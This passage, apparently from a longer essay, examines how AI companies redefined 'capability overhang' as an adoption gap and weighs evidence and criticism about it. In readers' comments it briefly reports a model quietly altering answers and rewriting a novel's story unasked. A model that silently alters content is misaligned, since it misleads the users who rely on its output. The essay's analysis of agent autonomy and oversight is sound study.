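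Microsoft's account of the talk, *Startups can do more right now with AI*, calls the overhang a major opportunity for founders willing to do the messy work. Scott described much of that work as "ugly-looking plumbing stuff". Suppose a start-up wants to sell a program that pays invoices. The model may be able to read an invoice on the first day, but the founders still have to connect it to each customer's accounting system, deal with pages scanned upside down, and send doubtful cases to a clerk.

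Scott also told the founders that AI agents need memory systems, and that training bigger models alone won't provide them. This makes it harder to say what the overhang contains. A model that can't remember its clients from one day to the next can't do an accountant's job, however well it answers tax questions. If a start-up later builds the memory, it could be described as either releasing an ability the model already had or adding a new one. Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because it could either bring out a hidden ability or teach a new one.

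### Altman's third axis

In the same month, Altman gave a financial reason for caring about the overhang. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, asked him what would happen to OpenAI's data centres if models stopped improving. OpenAI had committed to build about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure over many years, and Kantrowitz put its 2025 revenue at about $20 billion. Altman replied that people had found so little of the economic value in GPT-5.2, released the week before, that OpenAI could earn a huge amount more even if it stopped improving the model.

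Part of Altman's evidence was GDPval, a test that OpenAI designed. Experts compare a model's work with another expert's on tasks from more than 40 kinds of business activity, such as making a presentation or analysing a legal question. Kantrowitz read out results showing that GPT-5 Thinking, from the summer, had matched or beaten the human expert on 38.8 percent of tasks, and GPT-5.2 Thinking on 70.9 percent. Altman acknowledged that these are small, well-defined tasks that leave out teamwork and open-ended projects. But he thought anyone who would be at least as happy with the model's work seven times in ten should be using it a lot. He said people still ask the junior analyst to make the slides, and that he worked in much the old way himself.

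How much a user gains from a model that succeeds on seven tasks in ten depends partly on how long it takes to find the three failures. Ten tasks that each take a person an hour take 600 minutes in all. If checking the model's work takes 20 minutes a task and the person redoes the three failures, the total is 200 + 180 = 380 minutes, which saves more than a third of the time. If checking takes 45 minutes a task, the total is 450 + 180 = 630 minutes, which is slower than not using the model. Some people who ignore the model may therefore be making a sensible choice.

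Kantrowitz also asked why so many businesses said they were getting no return on AI. Altman doubted this, because customers had told OpenAI that they would pay ten times the price. Both reports could be true, since the customers who tell OpenAI they would pay more are likely those who have found a good use for the product.

People used to chart the future of AI with short or long timelines on one axis and slow or fast takeoff on the other. Altman then imagined a third axis, running from a small overhang to a big one. He said he must have assumed that if models were valuable, the world would quickly work out how to deploy them. It now looked to him as if "the overhang is going to be massive in most of the world".

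OpenAI's 2023 statement about AGI used the same chart. There, a compute overhang was a reason to expect a fast takeoff, so it affected where on the chart the world would end up. In the interview, overhang was a separate axis and meant unused abilities. Altman didn't mention the earlier overhang or explain how the two are related, although the interview seems to be the closest any of the company leaders came to connecting the new meaning with the old one.

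Altman expected some groups to be exceptions to slow adoption, above all programmers, who would become far more productive. Programmers also build AI systems, so if they use the models fully while other people hardly use them, AI research could speed up a great deal while most offices look the same as before. A large adoption overhang is therefore weak evidence that a takeoff will be slow.

### Who is supposed to adapt?

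Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used the term "model overhang" in a blog post at the end of December, writing that "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it" (Chopra, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Nadella warns of AI 'model overhang' in 2026*). The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* describes the overhang as abilities that trained models have but that people will unlock only later, through new prompts, fine-tuning or finding the right use.

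Researchers used the first two methods to find hidden abilities in GPT-3, so Nadella's meaning is fairly close to Clark's in 2022. But Clark worried that people would also discover new ways to misuse the models, while Nadella expected a "messy process of discovery" that would be worth going through. Nadella also thought developers would have to build systems that coordinate several models, remember things and control what each model may do, partly to work around the models' unpredictable failures.

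Nadella's post appeared while Microsoft was adding its AI assistant, Copilot, to more of Windows and Office. TechSpot pointed out that many Copilot functions still didn't work as advertised. People who give up on a function because it fails aren't leaving an ability unused, but a count of Copilot users wouldn't distinguish them from people who never tried it.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of products, put more of the responsibility on AI companies. *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* is a published version of a plan she had shared with OpenAI's staff. She expected the leading AI company to be the one that turned research into obviously useful products. More than 800 million people already used ChatGPT each week, so lack of access was not what held them back. She wanted ChatGPT to become a "super-assistant" that remembers people's goals and helps without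 waiting for a request. OpenAI would also build a system that let companies run and supervise many AI agents.

Some readers' comments on Simo's post suggest another reason for the gap. One reader had asked ChatGPT to compile notes on a novel about a war-weary nation, and it changed the story so that the people were happy and holding parades. Another wouldn't use the models in commercial work because they might quietly alter an answer instead of refusing to give one. A few complaints can't show how common such problems are, but these readers knew what they wanted from the model and had tried to get it.

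OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (18 January 2026) formally defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do now and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. OpenAI thought the whole world should track this gap. It promised to publish data on how AI affects work, widen access to its models, and make tools that people could adapt for themselves. It also admitted that it didn't know all the uses its models would turn out to have, so its definition covers undiscovered uses as well as neglected ones.

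Three days later the company addressed governments in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments adopt the company's products. He wrote that a few countries could pull so far ahead that the others would struggle to catch up, and he announced partnerships to bring AI into education in Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan and several other countries.

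After the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the capability overhang had kept coming up there. Estrada (2026) reported in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* that the finance chiefs Friar met were already convinced that AI was inevitable. They cared about returns, clean data and simpler systems, and Friar called this "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap". For example, a company with customer records in six incompatible databases would have to sort them out before even an excellent model could do much with them.

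### How quickly did they expect the gap to close?

In an interview on 5 February 2026, the day OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Altman spoke of an "intelligence overhang". According to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on GPT-5.3 Codex, the Capability Overhang* (2026), he thought tools that made the models easy to use would matter more than extra intelligence for a little while.

At Cisco's AI conference that month, he said the gap felt even bigger than it had when ChatGPT launched, but he gave no measurement. He also agreed that companies were adopting AI more slowly than he had expected, and said he had been "naive".

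Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026) lists the obstacles he saw, and training people wouldn't remove most of them:

- Nobody has a good way to control which data an AI agent may see. An agent needs broad access to be useful, and companies designed their permissions for employees.
- Most software assumes that only a person will use it. When Altman's agent read his messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, Slack marked them as read, so he could no longer tell which ones he had seen.
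- Current computers aren't suited to an AI that listens to every meeting, and the law doesn't clearly allow one to record a meeting, learn from it and delete the recording.

MarketBeat's *Microsoft Conference* reports that Scott, speaking at the same conference, said models were "way more powerful than what people are using them for". He added that AI had made writing code easy, and that the hard part was now reviewing it. Using an ability more can therefore move the delay somewhere else. If a team produces four times as much code but can review only as much as before, it won't release four times as much software.

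Scott returned to the subject in a talk on 1 June. In Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he warns against "uniform faith" that better models will lead to very fast deployment everywhere. Programming had improved quickly because a computer can test a program immediately and the AI can try again. Models can suggest experiments in particle physics, but people have to run the experiments on very expensive equipment, and there's no convenient way to feed the results back to the model.

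Scott also said that much of what he was building with AI in June hadn't been possible the previous November. That slightly weakens the complaint about slow adoption, because a hospital that plans its spending once a year could easily take more than seven months to approve a new program, even if its managers were enthusiastic.

In September, when OpenAI was introducing GPT-6 Astra, Friar was still writing about how to turn research into benefits for people and organisations. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) described projects that had been held up by time, cost or a lack of expertise and were becoming practical.

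### Anthropic's deployment overhang

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* introduced a narrower term, "deployment overhang", which means that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The people Anthropic studied were already using its products, mostly to write software, so this gap has little to do with whether people use AI at all.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

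The rise was smooth even though Anthropic released new models during those months. If the models' abilities had set the limit, Anthropic would have expected a jump with each release. It concluded that users were probably learning to trust the agent and giving it harder tasks, and that existing models could have worked alone for longer than they did. It said product improvements might also explain some of the increase. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled in about a month and new users are more cautious with the agent.

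Anthropic compared its figures with a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the longest stretches in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is how long a person would need and Claude may finish the same task much sooner. People also have good reason to give agents much shorter tasks than METR did, since few would let an agent change their company's payment system if it had an even chance of getting the job wrong.

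Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. Anthropic mostly recommended better monitoring and ways for people to step in, so it didn't treat more autonomy as a goal in itself.

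### Three gaps with one name

OpenAI used "capability overhang" for three different gaps within a few days. The report released with Osborne's post, *Ending the Capability Overhang*, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. The 18 January post and Friar's remarks use it for the gap between what the tools can do and the value captured from them. Osborne's post describes a gap between people who take advantage of the tools "and everybody else".

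In a hypothetical firm with ten bookkeepers, AI could do 20 hours of each one's weekly work. Nine of them use it for 2 hours of that work, and the tenth uses it for 14. Checking the AI's work takes half as long as doing the work themselves, so each hour they hand over saves half an hour. The typical bookkeeper therefore saves 1 hour a week but could save 10 by using AI for all 20 hours.

| What happens | Ability minus typical use | Possible saving minus typical saving | Heaviest user compared with typical user |
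|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18 hours | 9 hours | 7 times |
| A better model can do 30 hours, and nobody changes their habits | 28 hours | 14 hours | 7 times |
| The heaviest user cuts back to 2 hours | 18 hours | 9 hours | Equal |
| All ten give it 14 hours, but the firm has no use for the time saved | 6 hours | 10 hours | Equal |

In the second row, the first two gaps grow overnight because a company released a better model. By those definitions, OpenAI widens the overhang whenever it improves its products, even if customers are adopting them at a steady pace. The comparison between users doesn't change.

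The third row shows a weakness of comparing users with each other: the gap disappears because the only heavy user has stopped using AI. A government that followed only Osborne's measure could get the same result by discouraging its most advanced companies, which he certainly didn't intend. He was more concerned with inequality, and a difference between rich and poor users isn't an overhang in the usual sense, because it can exist without any unused capability.

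The last row, where everyone is using AI a great deal and the firm is no better off, is closest to the finance chiefs' concerns. In June, Scott similarly warned against treating activity as value. Captured value is probably the most useful of the three quantities and the hardest to measure, since somebody has to decide what the saved time was worth.

Anthropic's deployment overhang is a fourth quantity. If the bookkeeper who gives AI 14 hours of work still approves every entry it makes, they would be using AI as much as OpenAI wants but would have a large deployment overhang.

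### From a danger to a goal

When Clark wrote about a capability overhang in 2022, developers didn't know what their own models could do, a gap researchers can close by testing models more thoroughly, ideally before release. By 2026 developers thought they knew quite well, but customers still needed to find out. Closing that gap requires action from a much larger group, including founders, employees, finance departments and education ministries.

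Attitudes to closing the overhang also changed. If someone discovers that a released model can help with a serious crime, its makers may have only hours to respond, so they would prefer such discoveries to happen slowly or in private. But companies with a product to sell want people to discover its uses as soon as possible. OpenAI titled its report *Ending the Capability Overhang*, whereas people who worried about compute overhangs mostly wanted to avoid creating one.

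The argument still involved danger, but now for those who didn't use AI. Osborne warned countries about falling behind, and Altman said that companies slow to adopt AI co-workers would be at a huge disadvantage. Neither was warning about what would happen if the unused abilities came into use.

Still, the adoption overhang could also be released suddenly. Scott and Altman both compared the situation to ChatGPT's arrival, when a simple web page quickly brought an existing kind of model to a huge audience. If a better tool is again what's missing, adoption might not stay as slow as in 2026. Harmful uses would presumably spread along with useful ones.

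Precautions also account for part of the gap. Altman told the Cisco audience that he had planned never to give Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, full control of his computer, but did so after about two hours. Other people then persuaded him not to run it that way on his main machine, so he used a second laptop. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Removing these precautions will get more work out of the model and shrink the deployment overhang, but may also take away the chance to stop a mistake.

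OpenAI's January posts and Simo's plan don't mention the older meaning of "overhang" in AI risk writing. In Microsoft's account of the June talk, Scott discusses the "capability overhang", "as he has dubbed it", which could make readers think he invented the phrase. Anthropic at least avoided using Clark's term for something else by choosing "deployment overhang".

### What the companies stood to gain

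Every company in this account sells the products that would close the gap. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Friar said in January that a stock market listing was "a question of when". An investor who believes in a large overhang will expect that growth to continue without any scientific breakthrough. The claim also helps justify spending on data centres before the customers exist, which is how Altman used it in December.

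The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* interpreted Nadella's and Simo's statements together as an argument that users were the bottleneck. It noted reports that OpenAI was considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month, which customers would pay only if agents became much better at real work. Critics have also suspected that companies use the phrase "capability overhang" to excuse weak demand. Willison (2026) quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the phrase was a way to avoid admitting that a product doesn't clearly meet a need.

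OpenAI presented some of its business decisions as ways to reduce the overhang. Its 18 January post cited the free version of ChatGPT, partly funded by advertising, as an example of wider access. Altman said OpenAI sent engineers to work with customers because companies didn't know how to use what was already available. These measures could help both users and OpenAI, so the commercial motive doesn't show that the gap is imaginary, but it is a reason to want evidence from people who aren't selling AI.

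Closing the gap would also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI says that a typical power user uses seven times as much "thinking power" as a typical user, so if every typical user became a power user and efficiency stayed the same, OpenAI would need about seven times as much compute to serve them. Its total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 21 months. Closing the gap could take much less time if running models keeps getting cheaper, though Altman expects people to use AI more as prices fall.

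This is nearly the reverse of the scenario Shulman and Sandberg imagined in 2010, in which the hardware was ready before the software. In December 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had always been short of compute and expected to fall short of demand again in 2026. But he also told the Cisco audience that there might be temporary gluts while companies built new data centres. If a glut came while most customers were still learning what to do with AI, both chips and AI abilities would go unused.

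## How large is the adoption gap, and who disputes the label?

The most detailed attempt to measure the adoption gap comes from OpenAI, which sells AI. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the report OpenAI released with Osborne's post, counts reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself while it works through a problem. A question about the capital of Peru needs hardly any, while finding a contradiction in a long contract might take thousands. OpenAI calls a person's total their use of "thinking capabilities".

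OpenAI included only subscribers to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month, because they all get the same access to reasoning models.

| Comparison | Ratio of reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| User at the 95th percentile and the median user | 7 |
| The same two users, per message | Almost 3 |
| Average OpenAI employee and the median Plus user | 15 |
| The same two, per message | More than 5 |
| Leading and lagging countries, per Plus user | 3 |

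Heavy users therefore ask harder questions, and more of them. If the per-message figure is about 3, the rest of the factor of 7 presumably comes from sending a little over twice as many messages.

The employee figure may exaggerate the difference because it seems to compare an average with a median. If nine employees use 5 units each and a tenth employee uses 100, the average is 14.5, though the typical employee uses 5. But the true figure could also be higher, because OpenAI left out its employees' use of Codex, its software engineers' main tool.

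### Why a spread between users isn't a gap

In a footnote, OpenAI calls the comparison between users an "imperfect proxy" because it doesn't accurately measure the most the tools can do. This problem is bigger than a footnote suggests. As with Osborne's comparison, the ratio between users can be large even if nobody is leaving a useful ability unused.

Tokens also measure effort, not results. If a new model solved the same problems with half the tokens, everyone's use of "thinking capabilities" would halve, even though they got just as much done. Someone who sends the same badly worded question five times would count as a heavier user than someone who gets a good answer on the first try.

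OpenAI thinks its figures understate the overhang, partly because they leave out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. That is a good reason to think the spread among all users is wider than 7 to 1, but not that the median user is missing anything. A baker who has ChatGPT translate two letters a month to a flour supplier may already be getting everything she wants from it.

Researchers could measure the adoption gap directly by listing 100 things an office worker does in a week, testing which of them a model does well enough, and checking which ones the worker gives it. This would be slow and expensive, and people would argue about what counts as "well enough", but it would measure what OpenAI's definition describes.

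The figures in OpenAI's report that come closest to measuring an overhang are on tools people have never tried. Among people who used a paid Enterprise account in a given month, 19 percent had never used data analysis, which makes charts and summaries from a spreadsheet. In the same group, 14 percent had never used reasoning and 12 percent had never used search. These people had tools they didn't use, which looks more like an overhang than a ratio between users does. But some of the 19 percent may never work with spreadsheets, and the other 81 percent may have tried data analysis only once.

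OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used the more advanced features reported saving more time. The features may have saved them time, or people whose jobs suit AI may both use more features and save more time.

OpenAI partly acknowledges another problem with the comparison between countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries, but twenty dollars is a larger share of income there, so probably only the keenest users subscribe. Suppose two countries have the same population. Country A has 100,000 subscribers who use 1 unit each, and country B has 1,000 subscribers who use 3 units each. Country B uses three times as much per subscriber, but country A uses about 33 times as much in total. A government that relied on this ranking could conclude that its country was ahead when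 hardly anyone there used the product.

### How many firms use AI at all?

The US Census Bureau asks a simpler question of a representative sample of businesses. Every two weeks, it surveys firms about whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of firms were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026.

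The rate varies widely by sector and firm size. At the start of May it was 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. Among firms with at least 250 employees it was 37 percent. Use rose over those months among firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

These figures are hard to compare with older ones because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no. It now asks about AI "in any business function". In an April note, the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use by the end of June matched those plans. Use therefore seems to have about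 doubled in half a year, but the new wording could account for much of the increase.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of responses to the Bureau's more detailed questions, gives some idea of how deeply firms use AI. From November 2025 to January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, such as marketing and human resources, and 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, only 50 to 60 percent used AI.

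These figures show that most American firms don't use AI and that most of the rest use it narrowly. They don't measure how much more these firms could usefully do with it. A four-person roofing company that reports not using AI might be missing a great deal, or it might have correctly judged that AI wouldn't help much with its work.

A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use. In late 2023, the share of firms using AI grew by 14 percent over six months, when firms had expected it to grow by more than a quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, a little over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Firms have become good at predicting their own AI use, and this limited evidence shows little sign yet of the sudden rush that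 the word "overhang" suggests.

### Do the gains reach a company's accounts?

The consulting firm McKinsey gives a much higher estimate. It surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

The two surveys don't really contradict each other. The Census Bureau counts the roofing company and a bank with 200,000 employees as one firm each. In McKinsey's survey, 36 percent of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey also sells advice on using AI, and people with no interest in AI may be less likely to complete its questionnaire.

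McKinsey's results are more useful for what happens after adoption:

- Eighty percent of respondents who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity.
- Only 37 percent said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that said they were scaling it up had risen from 38 to 44 percent.
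- Only 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and described its value as significant. That share was also unchanged.

Both results can be true, as in the hypothetical firm that had no use for the time its bookkeepers saved. But the 80 percent figure is self-reported, and about 72 percent of those who answered the question were senior managers or executives. Those who had just approved large AI budgets may have been biased in judging whether AI was working.

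About a fifth of respondents said their organisations limited their use of AI because of its running costs. OpenAI's phrase tends to obscure this reason for unused capability. A company that knows exactly what a coding agent could do, and decides that it costs too much, has no overhang that staff training could reduce.

Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that the limit is increasingly an organisation's "ability to absorb change". Nearly three-quarters of the most successful group had fundamentally redesigned the way they do some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others. But the successful group has only 92 respondents, and successful companies may simply find it easier to reorganise.

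### More code, but few more finished programs

The strongest independent evidence concerns programmers, the heaviest users of AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, combining public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

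After developers adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, their commits (batches of saved changes) rose by 180 percent and the number of projects they worked on rose by 50 percent, but releases (finished versions given to users) rose by only 30 percent. Coding agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent.

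The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of the work needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights (the weights are made up),

output = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

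where *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort on reviewing and launching it, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.

1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to 1.24.
2. If code becomes unlimited, output still only reaches 1.26.
3. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort doubles, output reaches about 2.27.

These developers had already adopted the tools, so teaching them to use AI would add very little. The time people need to check code and decide what to publish holds back the remaining gains.

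Users also have to want the result. The same researchers found that the number of new apps across the Apple, Google Play, Chrome and SourceForge marketplaces had increased overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

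### Are people using it badly, or is it the wrong product?

OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, attributes the gap to how workers use AI. At a conference in February 2026, he said they give AI tasks that are too small, such as using a chatbot as a search engine, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) quotes him as saying that closing this gap is "the biggest story in AI in 2026".

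He has a point. A new manager often makes the same mistakes with an assistant, first asking for photocopies, then for a complete marketing strategy, and only later learning to ask for a draft of one section. The Enterprise users who have never tried data analysis fit his account, as do the workers who report saving more time with advanced features.

It's awkward for a company to say that customers are using its product incorrectly. Semafor cited the Palm Pilot and Betamax as superior technologies that never won over enough people. If users can't tell which tasks are the right size, the product could do more to show them.

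Evans, the analyst whom Willison quoted, makes that criticism more forcefully. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he thinks OpenAI lacks clear *product-market fit*, the business term for a product that people plainly want. He objects there to the phrase "capability gap", from the title of Simo's post, so he is attacking the idea more than the word "overhang".

Evans notes that only 5 percent of ChatGPT's users pay, and that 80 percent sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. The users he has in mind know what ChatGPT is and how it works but can't think of anything to do with it on an ordinary day. OpenAI hopes advertising will pay for giving them its best models. Evans doubts that a better model will help these users, and suspects that a chatbot is the wrong product for many purposes, however good the model is.

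His numbers are inconclusive. He describes the 80 percent as using ChatGPT "a couple of times a week at most", but a thousand messages a year is about 19 a week, so someone just under his limit could be using it every day. And a free user who asks one important medical question a month may value the product highly. Still, his argument explains why people who already know how to use ChatGPT don't come back more often, which Chatterji's doesn't.

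### Is the ability as large as it looks?

Chatterji and Evans accept that the models can do a great deal, but other critics think that part of the gap comes from overestimating them. *AI's Reliability Gap* criticizes most analysts for caring more about what AI can do at its best than about what it does on average. People with money or status at stake need something they can depend on.

The difference can be large in work with many steps. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it completes a 20-step job without an error 0.95<sup>20</sup> of the time, or about 36 percent. It would look nearly ready on a test of single steps, but a user who needs the whole job done would reasonably choose not to use it. OpenAI says popular benchmarks prove AI can "reliably" do a meaningful share of office tasks. It cites GDPval, on which GPT-5.2 reached expert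 level about 70 percent of the time, a rate few people would call reliable in an accountant.

Company demonstrations can raise expectations in the same way. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. By Google's own account, the prompt had grown to "many thousands of lines". Google didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs, and it didn't report whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems on the internet.

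They thought the result added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. But one run that a company chose to publish isn't enough for a customer to estimate how often such runs succeed. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan makes the wider point that we can't learn whether products are useful by evaluating a model.

This explanation works less well for programming. Demirer and colleagues found very large increases in the work that developers did with AI, which is hard to explain if AI's ability shows up mostly in benchmarks.

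### Does every important technology spread slowly?

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI will change the economy at about the pace of electricity or computers. They describe several "speed limits" that delay the economic effects of a new ability, because firms have to build products, rearrange their work and deal with regulation. On this view, the gap in 2026 is normal for a few years after a major invention and doesn't need a special name.

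India's Aadhaar identity system shows how much institutions can matter to adoption. Fingerprint and iris recognition weren't new when India introduced it, according to a 2025 commentary in Fortune. The change was that a government authority set standards and took responsibility for verification, so bank clerks didn't have to judge whether a fingerprint match was trustworthy. People who want AI to check insurance claims may be waiting for a similar authority, which better prompts won't provide.

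OpenAI's report uses the same history, opening with steam engines and semiconductors, and says the biggest gains come from putting inventions to everyday use. The two sides therefore agree about the past but disagree about whether companies and governments can speed up adoption.

A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) draws a different lesson from earlier technologies, many of which came with too much investment and a "massive capital overhang". Canal and railway companies in the nineteenth century, for example, ended up with far more capacity than they needed. This overhang consists of unused infrastructure, whereas OpenAI is worried about unused AI capabilities. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the speed of adoption, though, the owners of AI data centres may have to worry about the Fed's kind of overhang.

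The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead, that reliability lags behind ability, and that adoption is slow where safety matters. It objects that Kapoor and Narayanan use these points to minimise AI's impact. The objection is fair, because slow adoption doesn't show that the eventual effects will be small. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, but nearly all of them eventually did.

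### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of the existing evidence fits more than one explanation, but an experiment could better distinguish between them. Suppose an insurance company randomly divides 4,000 claims handlers into four groups for a year and gives everyone a chatbot. The first group gets nothing else. The second also gets training in which tasks to give the chatbot. The third also gets AI inside the claims software that drafts decisions without being asked. The fourth gets the same software as the third, plus new rules that no longer require a second signature on small claims.

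| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Workers choose the wrong tasks (Chatterji) | The trained group settles many more claims and keeps doing so after the training has worn off |
| The chatbot is the wrong product (Evans) | The group with built-in AI does much better without any training |
| The models aren't reliable enough | No group does much better, because handlers spend the time they save on checking and correcting |
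| Organisations change slowly (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Handlers with built-in AI draft decisions faster, but only the group with new rules settles many more claims |

The company could then repeat the experiment with a newer, more reliable model and change nothing else. If even the handlers with only a chatbot used it far more, that would support the reliability explanation. Evans would expect their use to change little.

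Evidence from one insurer couldn't show how long an economy takes to adapt, and the answer could differ by industry. For programmers, the evidence already favours a bottleneck in the human work that follows the AI's, which is closest to Kapoor and Narayanan's view. For ordinary ChatGPT users, Evans's account seems at least as good as Chatterji's, though neither has a trial to support it. The weakest evidence is for a large stock of valuable ability that training alone would release, and it comes mainly from OpenAI.

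### Who objects to the word?

Most of these critics dispute what the gap means and say little about the name. AI safety writers, who had used "capability overhang" for abilities hidden inside a model, don't seem to have objected much when companies gave it a new meaning. The closest thing to an objection is Stein-Perlman's 2023 post *Taboo "compute overhang"*, but it is about a different overhang and predates OpenAI's report by almost three years. He also asked people to define "takeoff speed", "transformative AI" and "warning shot" whenever they use them precisely, so he was objecting to loose language in general.

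Some writers have adopted the newer meaning but still see the overhang as dangerous. globalgovernance.eu's *The Capability Overhang*, an essay on AI, thinking and work, warns of economic instability and a "cognitive atrophy trap". It calls for social safety nets and regulation designed for the worst cases, whereas OpenAI plans training and start-up programmes.

Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between useful and harmful applications gives safety writers a practical reason to care about the wording. Their speed limits apply to a hospital or bank that has to reorganise before it benefits from AI, but they point out that an attacker can cause harm without that slow process. A new ability to find weaknesses in software could therefore go unused in most companies for years, while criminals could be using it within weeks. Census adoption figures would show a large gap both before and after criminals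 got the ability, so they couldn't be used to predict the attack.
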